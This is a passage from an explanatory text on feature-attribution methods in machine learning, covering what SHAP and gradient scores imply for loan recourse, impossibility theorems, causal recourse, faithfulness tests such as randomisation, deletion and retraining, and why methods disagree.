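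Taking absolute values may also have hidden a difference between the networks. Suppose four watermark pixels score 1, 1, 1 and 1 in a confounded network, where they all count towards "dog", and 1, −1, 1 and −1 in a balanced one, where their effects cancel. The average absolute score is 1 in both, but the scores sum to 4 in the confounded network and 0 in the balanced one. Clark and colleagues did not report such sums.

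Another objection is that the watermark may have affected all the networks. A balanced network might use watermark pixels to correct the parts of the animal underneath, as with any suppressor. The watermark scored highest in networks trained without watermarks, and these networks also ranked images less accurately when some had watermarks. The high scores may therefore correctly reflect that an unfamiliar feature disrupted these networks. When the comparison includes them, the training condition explains 8% to 31% of the variation, which is hard to call negligible. Settling the matter would require measuring how much the watermark changed each network's output and comparing that with the scores, which the experiment did not do.

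The experiment also used one fairly small type of network and the default settings of each method. Clark and colleagues defend the defaults on the grounds that the methods' developers often recommend them, and that tuning a method to find a known watermark would not help someone who doesn't know what to look for. This is a good defence of the experiment as a test of ordinary practice. The objections leave open whether the heatmaps described the networks correctly. Even so, a bright watermark is not good evidence of a shortcut, because it was also bright for networks that had learned none. The shortcut did show up in the classification results, where the confounded networks' score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

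## What a score says about changing the feature

A loan applicant who is turned down and shown a list of importance scores will probably want to know what to change. Two common readings of the scores seem to answer that. In the first, a positive score means that raising the feature raises the output, and a negative score means that raising it lowers the output. In the second, a score of zero means that the feature makes no difference.

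Both readings are wrong even for the lender's linear model, 3·income − 2·debt. The applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 4 had SHAP scores of −3 for income and 0 for debt, yet each extra unit of income would raise her total by 3. If the lender approves totals of 0 or more, cutting her debt from 4 to 1.5 would raise her total from −5 to 0 and get her the loan, while raising her income to the average of 2 would leave her at −2.

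A reader who knows the model is linear can partly correct the first reading by dividing a feature's score by the feature's difference from its average. For income, this gives −3/(1 − 2) = 3, the correct coefficient. For debt, which is exactly average, it gives 0/0, so the score contains no information about the coefficient.

The repair doesn't work for curved functions. One example is f(x) = x² − x at x = 1, with baseline values spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5. The baseline values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, so the average output is 0.75, while the output at x = 1 is 0. Since x is the only feature, completeness gives it the whole difference, −0.75. Dividing by the distance from the average, which is 1, leaves the score at −0.75. But the slope at x = 1 is 2x − 1 = 1, so raising x slightly raises the output. The second reading fails for 4x² − x at the same point and with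 the same baseline, because the output and the average output are both 3, which makes the score 0 even though the slope is 7.

### Two models with the same score

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that such failures are possible for every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It treats reading a score as a hypothesis test. The reader has two hypotheses about the model near an input, for example that raising a feature raises the output or that it lowers the output. The reader then uses the scores to choose between them by any rule, including a random one.

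Two numbers measure how good the rule is: its probability of being right when the first hypothesis is true, and its probability of being right when the second is true. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. Ignoring the scores and tossing a fair coin gives ½ for each, a total of 1. By the theorem, no rule based on complete and linear scores can guarantee a total above 1.

The reason is that two models can have the same score and behave in opposite ways. With the baseline used above, these two functions are an example:

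| | x² − x | 0.75 − 0.75·x |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average output over the baseline | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Score of x | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Output at x = 1.1 | 0.11 | −0.075 |

A reader who takes a negative score to mean that raising x lowers the output is right about the second function and wrong about the first. Taking it to mean that raising x raises the output is right only for the first. If the reader answers "raises" with probability p on seeing −0.75, the chance of being right is p for the first function and 1 − p for the second, so the two chances always add up to 1.

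The same construction works with many features. Two models can be identical except for a term in one feature, which rises near the input in one model and falls in the other. We can add to one model an adjustment that depends only on that feature and is zero near the input but nonzero farther away. This leaves the model's behavior near the input unchanged but shifts its average output over the baseline. By linearity, the feature's score shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction. The right adjustment makes the two models' scores equal, so no rule based on the scores can distinguish the models.

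This argument assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the reader is asking about, since otherwise the adjustment would not affect the average. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues show that neural networks easily satisfy the second assumption. Linear models do not, which is why the coefficient could be recovered from the applicant's income score.

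The theorem is narrower than some summaries suggest. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes it as showing that feature attributions often fail to test properties of a model in general settings. But the proof does not apply to plain gradients, which are not complete, and it doesn't imply that SHAP scores mislead readers about most models or about any particular model.

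### Results for trained networks

The guarantee concerns the worst case. The functions in the table were not trained on data, and ordinary networks might behave more predictably. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on trained networks, using tabular data and images. They set two tasks, one for each reading of a score. The first was to decide which way to change a feature to get a better output, and the second was to decide whether the model is insensitive to a feature.

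SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance. Methods that describe the model's behaviour near the input could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did better on images. So the worst-case reply doesn't hold for SHAP and Integrated Gradients on these tasks, though the tabular results show that some scores can help when the model is simple enough.

The sign of a nonzero gradient is also guaranteed to show whether a small enough change in the feature will raise or lower the output. The guarantee doesn't extend to larger changes, because a tiny ripple like the one described earlier can reverse the gradient's sign while hardly changing the output. It may hold only for changes as small as a millionth of a dollar in an applicant's income, which is less than any change she could make.

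Another reply is that the score of −0.75 correctly describes how far the output at x = 1 is below the average, and that Shapley's formula was never meant to predict the effect of raising x. This is a good defence of the calculation, but anyone who makes it also concedes the point to Bilodeau and colleagues, who object to using such scores to infer what the model would do.

Günther and colleagues ask how much a reader must already know about a model for an explanation to add anything. They start with every function the model might be, given what the reader knows, and keep those that match the model's output at the explained input. Then they keep only those that also have the same explanation as the model at that input. They call the explanation informative if this last step makes the set of functions less complex, meaning less able to fit random labels.

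A model's gradient at one point is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. Almost any such function can be bent in a tiny region around the point to have the required gradient, without changing its values at the other points in a sample. Similarly, SHAP scores are not informative if the model could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative if the reader knows that the function has small slopes and little curvature, and SHAP scores become informative if the reader knows that the tree is shallow.

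Günther and colleagues conclude that a developer should disclose how smooth or simple the model is, or show that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. They call current explanations of single predictions "meaningless" without such assurances. That is too strong for a reader who only wants the slope at one point, which the gradient gives exactly. But the warning is fair for anyone who expects the explanation to hold for other inputs, including the one an applicant would have after acting on it.

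### Running the model on changed inputs

Anyone who can run the model can find out what a change would do by making the change and looking at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely first, and report that repeated runs of the model can then do better than many complex scoring methods. For x² − x, starting from x = 1, the results are:

| New value of x | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
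|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output | +0.75 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.75 | +2 |

Raising x helps, lowering it a little hurts, and lowering it a lot helps again. No single number could represent this pattern, so querying the model is useful partly because it requires the user to specify a change. Occlusion is a query of this kind, and its score gives the exact effect of one change, setting the feature to its baseline value.

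Checking one proposed change to a feature takes one extra run of the model, but searching for any change that would alter the decision takes more. If 5% of a feature's possible values would alter the decision, 90 values chosen at random would miss all of them about 1% of the time. Trying every combination of ten values for each of three features takes 1,000 runs, and for ten features it takes 10 billion. Running the model also requires access to it, which a lender may not give to its applicants.

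A query can also be about the decision rather than the output. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) shows that a feature with a large importance weight may have no effect on the decision. For example, the applicant's income accounts for her whole shortfall from the average, but raising it to the average would not get her the loan.

Many lenders explain a refusal by listing the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) shows that these lists can include features that the applicant could change without getting a better result. Applicants also receive such lists when no change available to them would alter the prediction. The paper proposes using a responsiveness score instead, which is the probability that a person can reach the desired prediction by changing one particular feature.

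Suppose the lender's applicant could raise her income only to 2, and could reduce her debt to 3, 2, 1 or 0. The higher income would give a total of −2, so income has a responsiveness of 0. The four lower debts would give totals of −3, −1, 1 and 3, so debt has a responsiveness of ½ if all four are equally likely. SHAP, by contrast, ranked income above debt.

The responsiveness score depends on a list of possible changes, which somebody has to supply. Because it considers one feature at a time, it can also miss changes that work only in combination. Changing the applicant's income to 2 and debt to 3 would bring the total to 0, although neither change is enough by itself.

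### Useful directions and stable ones

Recourse is advice on how to reverse an unfavourable decision. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) prove that any attribution method whose scores always point an applicant in a useful direction must sometimes give very different advice to nearly identical people.

An attribution method is "recourse sensitive" if, whenever a person could get a good enough result by changing their features by at most some distance δ, the list of scores points towards such a change. Only the direction of the scores matters, not their size. A method is "robust" if its scores are a continuous function of the input, so they don't jump between one person and a nearly identical one. The theorem is that, for any reasonable measure of a good enough result, there is a continuous model for which no attribution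 method has both properties.

A model as simple as f(x) = x² shows why. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can move x by at most 1:

1. Moving left works if (x − 1)² − x² is at least 0.5, which is true when x is 0.25 or less.
2. Moving right works when x is −0.25 or more.
3. So the score must be negative for people below −0.25, who can only move left, and positive for people above 0.25, who can only move right.
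4. A continuous score that goes from negative to positive must be zero somewhere between −0.25 and 0.25.
5. The person at that point gets a score of zero, which points nowhere, although moving in either direction would be enough for at least one of them, and here for both.

SmoothGrad gives this function a score of 2x, so the person with no guidance is the one at x = 0.

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated automatic check of profile pictures. The check takes the average brightness of the person and of the background, squares the difference, and rejects the picture if the result is too low. When the person and background are about equally bright, making the background either darker or lighter would help. For one such rejected picture, gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all produced flat maps, with the same score across the whole picture. Following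 any of them would have changed every pixel equally or not at all, leaving the contrast as it was.

This theorem covers more methods than that of Bilodeau and colleagues, because it does not assume completeness or linearity. It also covers counterfactual explanations, which propose a changed input that would get the desired result. The nearest such input always gives useful advice, but that advice can change abruptly when the original input changes slightly. The theorem's conclusion is weaker in one respect, since it shows that a problematic model exists for every method, not that every model is problematic. For a yes/no decision with no limits on which features can change, a method can have both properties if the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that every point on a straight line between two accepted inputs is also accepted. Linear classifiers meet this condition.

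Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness before recourse, which seems right for someone who wants a loan. They also suggest listing several options instead of one. "Make the background darker or lighter" is useful advice for the whole group in the middle, and a list of options can change gradually from one person to the next even when a single recommendation can't. An attribution can't give such a list because it has only one number per feature.

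### Changing the input and changing the world

So far, "changing a feature" has meant giving the model a different number. An applicant has to change her circumstances, and that can change several of the model's inputs at once. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, separates what caused a model to produce its output from how the real features affect one another, and both of these from what a person is able to control. Importance scores and direct queries concern only the first. An applicant needs all three, and a lender who cares about repayment needs to know something more:

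| Question | What the answer requires |
|---|---|
| What would the model output if it received a different number? | Access to the model |
| What would it output if the applicant acted? | Also, how her features affect one another |
| Would she be more likely to repay? | Also, which features affect repayment |

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a loan applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The model approves a loan if the salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000, and her total is $200,000. To get the loan by changing only one input, she would need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

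But suppose that people in her position save 30% of their salary. A raise of $10,000 would then add $3,000 to her balance, and $85,000 + 5·$28,000 is exactly $225,000. The model's gradient for salary is 1, which is correct when only the salary input changes. But each extra dollar of salary also adds $0.30 to her balance, so it raises the total by 1 + 5·0.3 = 2.5. Advice based on the gradient alone would therefore overstate the raise she needs by a factor of 2.5.

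Ignoring such effects can also produce advice that fails. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, farmers are choosing where to plant rice, and a model predicts a better yield at a higher altitude if everything else stays the same. But moving 100 metres uphill also lowers the temperature by about 1°C, so the predicted yield may not improve.

To predict the effect of an action, Karimi and colleagues use a structural causal model. This is a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on the others and on circumstances particular to the person. For the applicant the calculation has three steps:

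1. Work out her particular circumstances from the present data. Her balance is 0.3·$75,000 plus $2,500, so the $2,500 is specific to her.
2. Replace the equation for the feature she acts on with its new value, a salary of $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. Her balance becomes 0.3·$85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

The loan model doesn't contain these equations, and they usually can't be determined from data on salaries and balances. If salary and balance rise together only because both increase with age, a raise might not affect savings as the data suggest. Karimi and colleagues assume that there are no such hidden common causes, and that the equations are fully known and can be used to recover each person's circumstances. Few lenders could meet these conditions exactly, but a rough knowledge of which features affect which would still help them see where a recommendation based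 on inputs alone is likely to go wrong.

Even an action that changes the decision may not make the applicant any more likely to repay. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) points out that a feature can affect the prediction without affecting the outcome that the model predicts. A suppressor is one such feature. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, in which a person opens dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit score. A high importance score for the number of accounts could be accurate about the model and still encourage this.

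Whether that is bad advice depends on whose aims it serves. An applicant may only want the loan, but a loan she can't repay could harm her too. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, therefore distinguish acceptance, which reverses the model's decision, from improvement, which changes the real condition the decision is meant to track. They recommend only actions that lead to improvement, and design the decision system to stay accurate after people have acted. If the causal knowledge is correct, people who improve can then also expect to be accepted.

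Advice that helps people get accepted without making them more likely to repay may stop working as more people follow it. If many unreliable borrowers open extra accounts, the number of accounts no longer predicts repayment, and a lender that retrains its model will give the feature less weight. Avasarala and colleagues study this cycle for linear models. In their analysis, each person takes the action with the best balance of predicted gain and cost, the action changes other features and possibly the true outcome, and the lender then retrains. They prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people's responses are weak enough. In their experiments on credit data, models that took the causal effects into account gave people less incentive to manipulate features that don't affect repayment. The calculation requires an estimate of how strongly each action affects the other features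 and repayment, and importance scores don't provide one.

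## Tests of faithfulness, and why methods disagree

Before acting on a score, a user needs some assurance that it describes the model correctly. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. A heatmap that highlights a tumour is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model would give the same output without that region. A heatmap that highlights a hospital's logo seems implausible, but it may be faithful if the model relied on the logo.

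Research on language models often adds a third quality, utility. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes it as helping users achieve their goals. A useful explanation can still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but the highlights would not reflect how the model works.

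Faithfulness is hard to measure because for most models there is no correct answer to compare a score with. People can't supply one, because they need the explanation to understand the model in the first place. A radiologist can outline a tumour in a scan, for example, but the model may use other parts of the image. Even full knowledge of the model is not enough, since methods disagreed about which feature of the running example ranks first. Researchers therefore test for properties that they think any faithful explanation should have.

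### Randomising the model

If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests:

- **Parameters.** Replace the network's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back to the input, and compute a new map after each step.
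- **Labels.** Shuffle the labels of the training images, train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps in several ways, including rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same even when every layer of a large image classifier was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. They concluded that methods that fail these tests cannot help debug a model.

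The verdict on Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on the signs of the scores. Three pixels are enough to show why:

| Pixel | Value | Gradient, trained | Product | Gradient, randomised | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | −2 | −1.8 |

If the signs are ignored, both sets of products rank the pixels C, B, A, because the pixel values largely determine the size of the products. With the signs included, the order is C, A, B for the trained network and B, A, C for the randomised one. In the experiments, a bird remained visible in the maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately.

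Later work weakened this evidence against guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a method can fail the test because of the images chosen. In a picture of a single handwritten digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so the maps of a trained and an untrained network may look alike even if the method works. They therefore joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both pictures for an untrained one. Its maps can therefore depend on the network's parameters, although Yona and Greenfeld judged this by looking at examples. They don't show that the maps distinguish between classes, which the maps failed to do for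 the cat and dog photograph.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) finds that a method ignoring the network and drawing fresh random noise every time would score extremely well on these checks, because two noisy maps have nothing in common. Raw gradient maps are noisy, so their good results may partly reflect that noise.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers still work as before. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, and the lake should stay dark in the map. Strong signals also tend to survive randomisation. Suppose one unit outputs 10 and another outputs 1, and both feed into a unit with random weights. If the first makes a positive contribution, the chance that the second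 makes a larger one is only about 3%. Some networks also have connections that copy a signal past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should hardly have changed.

For comparison, Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring regions of photographs with blurred patches and recorded how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) did much better on this test than gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Binder helped to develop LRP and so is not a neutral judge, but the argument about noise doesn't depend on which method benefits. They would keep randomisation as a pass-or-fail check and stop using it to rank methods.

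Some researchers still read more into the randomisation test than it shows. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed greatly under randomisation and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But random noise would change just as much, so passing the test rules out one kind of failure without showing that the highlighted regions are the right ones.

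### Deletion and insertion

A more direct test is to remove the features a method ranks highest and see whether the output changes. In the deletion version, the tester replaces parts of an image with something meant to be uninformative, starting with the highest-ranked part, and plots the model's confidence after each step. A good ranking makes the confidence fall quickly, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion version starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a good ranking gives a large area.

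One objection to deletion tests is that the altered images look unlike anything the model saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their classifier was right on 76.68% of test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, and the original classifier failed mainly because it had never seen images like these. So a fall in confidence after deletion can have little to do with the importance of the deleted pixels.

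The choice of replacement can also change the test result. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, used 1,022 magnetic resonance scans of single breasts, each labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a vision transformer on 792 of the scans and tested explanations on 116. The model's accuracy was only 57%, but an explanation can be faithful to a poor model.

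They removed patches in four ways. Three fill the patch with a fixed value: one far darker than anything in the scans ("black"), one far brighter ("white"), or the darkest value in the same scan. The fourth, attention masking, makes the network leave the patch out when it combines information from different parts of the image. These are the areas under the deletion curve for four of the methods, where lower is better:

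| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and the other two new methods combine gradients with the transformer's own weights for combining patches.

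Poolpol and colleagues stress that the best-scoring method changes with the replacement. The averages do differ in this way, but the 95% confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap in every column, so it is unclear which is better. The difference between the columns is more convincing. With black patches, no method clearly beats random removal, and someone who ran only that test might conclude that all the maps are worthless. With attention masking, the gap between random removal and the best methods is 0.176. The rankings must therefore contain some information about which patches the output depends on, which the test with black patches failed to detect.

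Other settings also affected the scores. With attention masking, Grad-SAM and HiResCAM almost tied on deletion, but HiResCAM averaged better on insertion, 0.583 against 0.525. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, ignoring their signs, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. Some maps in the study don't refer to any class, so comparing them directly with ordinary Grad-CAM would be unfair.

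A removal test also favours methods that define importance by removal. The running example has only two possible orders, and these are the outputs as each feature takes its replacement value:

| Replacement values | x1 removed first | x2 removed first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 11, 0, 0 | 11, 2, 0 | x1 first |
| (1, 0) | 11, 11, 2 | 11, 2, 2 | x2 first |

When zeros replace the removed features, the test rates gradients, occlusion and Shapley values, which rank x1 first, above Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, which rank x2 first. All of these scores were calculated correctly. No method can beat occlusion on the first removal if occlusion uses the same replacement values as the test, because its top feature is by definition the one whose removal lowers the output most. Interventional scores did better in the loan experiment of Chen and colleagues for the same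 reason.

None of this matters to an engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails and outputs zero, because the test measures exactly that. But it is unfair to use the test to rank methods that measure something else, such as the effect of a tiny change. Jacovi and Goldberg also note that such tests assume that different features contribute independently. The interaction in the running example breaks that assumption.

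### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to deal with unfamiliar inputs. They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images, so that altered test images would no longer be unfamiliar. If the new networks are much less accurate, the removed pixels held information that the remaining ones could not replace. The test takes a lot of computation, since Hooker and colleagues evaluated 18 methods on three sets of photographs and trained five networks for each setting.

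In these tests, removing the pixels ranked highest by gradients, guided backpropagation or Integrated Gradients reduced accuracy no more than removing pixels at random, and usually less. An edge detector did as well as these methods or better. SmoothGrad was also no better than random, but two variants of it were far better. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance.

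The methods did poorly partly because of how their rankings treated negative scores. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the three basic methods, all three became slightly better than random. Squaring changes the ranking only by moving pixels with strongly negative scores up, so the original rankings had put some influential pixels at the bottom.

Later work found a more serious problem, that blurry maps score better on the test. There was an early hint in the 2021 paper *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, whose method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM but matched it once the maps were smoothed. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, studied the effect systematically by blurring maps from several methods and comparing the retrained networks' accuracy with and without blurring. Blurring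 improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a variant designed to reduce distortions in removal tests. But blurring uses only the finished map, so it cannot add information about the model.

The shape of the removed area explains much of this. Song and colleagues removed half of each picture in a set of bird photographs without consulting any model. When they removed scattered random pixels, retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy, because neighbouring pixels are similar and the gaps are easy to fill. When they removed one random rectangle, accuracy was 28%. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. Those two methods may therefore have succeeded partly because of the shape of their maps.

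Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new network isn't the one that the map explains. In a simplified version of an example from Song and colleagues, the correct label equals the first of two random bits. A rule that always marks the first bit gets a perfect score, even for a faulty model that uses only the second bit, because nothing useful remains once the first bit is removed. A faithful map of the faulty model would mark the second bit and get the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ, and that redundant features can hide each other's importance. A good retraining score is thus evidence about which features contain useful information, and only indirectly about how a particular model uses them.

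### Planted shortcuts and other known answers

Researchers can create a known correct answer by designing the task themselves. They plant a clue in the data, train a model that can succeed only by using it, and check whether the clue receives high importance scores. Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT this way on simulated DNA.

Yona and Greenfeld did the same with handwritten digits. They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each picture, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Both were right 99% of the time. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. Because the pictures were identical, the difference between the maps must have come from the networks. Without this comparison, a method could appear to pass the test just by highlighting the added shape. In the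 watermark experiment of Clark and colleagues, heatmaps highlighted the planted mark even for networks that had not learned to use it as a clue.

Researchers can also check a faithfulness test on data where they know which features matter. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and evaluated the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. When they removed features in this order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed 75% of the features and started removing the four informative ones.

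However, the designer of a task knows where the clue is but doesn't know how the network uses the rest of the picture. If a circle overlaps a digit, the network may need the digit's pixels to distinguish the circle's strokes from the digit's. A faithful map would then give some of the digit's pixels high scores, as it would for any suppressor, and the test would count those scores as errors. A method that succeeds with circles and rectangles may also fail with faint textures in a medical scan.

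Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to be unfaithful in some cases, because an explanation is simpler than the model and must leave something out. They regard further proofs that a method is "not faithful" as unproductive, and would rather know how faithful it is for a given model, task or group of inputs. Planted clues suit this aim well. For example, a hospital could add a known mark to some of its own scans, train one model that needs the mark and one that doesn't, and check whether its chosen method distinguishes the two models.

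### How often methods disagree

Few practitioners run any of these tests, but many compare methods with one another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all said that the raw numbers from different methods are not comparable. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

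Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method gives an applicant's income, debt and age scores of −6, −4 and 1, and another gives them 5, −1 and 2. Ranking the features by the size of their scores, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three features that both lists contain | 1 |
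| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | ⅓ |
| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same sign | ⅔ |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both methods put in the same order | ⅔ |

The same two explanations can agree perfectly under one measure and not at all under another. Feature agreement scores are also inflated when there are few features to choose from.

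They then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They used records of defendants scored by COMPAS, the German loan applications, news articles and photographs. The defendants' records had seven features, and ten of the fifteen pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some people, meaning that the two methods ranked the features in closer to opposite order than to the same order. Agreement was generally lower for the loan applications, which have twenty features. It was lowest for the news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same positions.

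Photographs gave both the highest and the lowest agreement between methods. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. The lower value may exaggerate how different the maps look to a person, because two maps that mark neighbouring pixels along the same edge look alike but rank the pixels differently.

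Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same defendant and asked which they would rely on, to see how people handle such conflicts. When participants saw a disagreement, they often chose KernelSHAP and hardly ever chose gradient times input. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition. A match with intuition makes an explanation plausible, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is faithful.

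Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, 36% had no way to resolve the conflict, and 14% used a measure of faithfulness. The paper's headline figure is that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or no solution. This appears to combine the first two groups, which total only 12 people, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

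### Different questions, and what they leave unexplained

The methods may disagree because they answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because choosing between them means choosing between sets of assumptions.

Krishna and colleagues' results largely support this. On the two tabular datasets, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. Gradients and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while the other two measure contributions. The split appeared even for logistic regression, a linear model whose output passes through a fixed curve. As in the lender's formula, one feature can have the larger coefficient while another has the larger product of coefficient and value. Krishna and colleagues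 suggest that complex models lead methods to produce "differently false explanations", but a method that measures sensitivity and one that measures contributions can disagree without either being wrong.

The reply works less well for methods that are supposed to measure the same thing. Gradients and SmoothGrad agreed on the tabular data, but Krishna and colleagues report high disagreement among gradient-based methods in general on photographs. SmoothGrad does average gradients over a wider neighbourhood, but a user who wants to know how sensitive a classifier is to a pixel rarely has a reason to prefer noise of 10% to noise of 20%. If the map changes greatly between the two, saying that they correspond to different questions doesn't help the user choose between them.

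One method can also give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, as LRP did for two small ones. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions. LRP is unfaithful under this assumption, but Jacovi and Goldberg don't endorse it. The assumption suits only users who care about the function and not about how a particular network computes it.

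Other disagreements are calculation errors, which arise when Integrated Gradients uses too few points or LIME too few samples. To avoid this, Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the scores settled, and for the defendants they calculated exact Shapley values from all 128 groups of the seven features. Someone who uses the default settings can't be sure the scores have settled. Sarpong and Commey also point out that people can deliberately manipulate explanations while leaving the prediction almost unchanged.

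A user can separate these cases by writing down the quantity each method is meant to estimate. If the quantities differ, as with a coefficient and a product, both scores can be right, and the user must choose the one the task requires. If the quantities are the same, at least one score is wrong, and with only a few features an exact calculation can show which.

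## Attention weights and word scores in language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. It outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text and repeats. A 200-token answer therefore involves 200 outputs, each with its own attribution.

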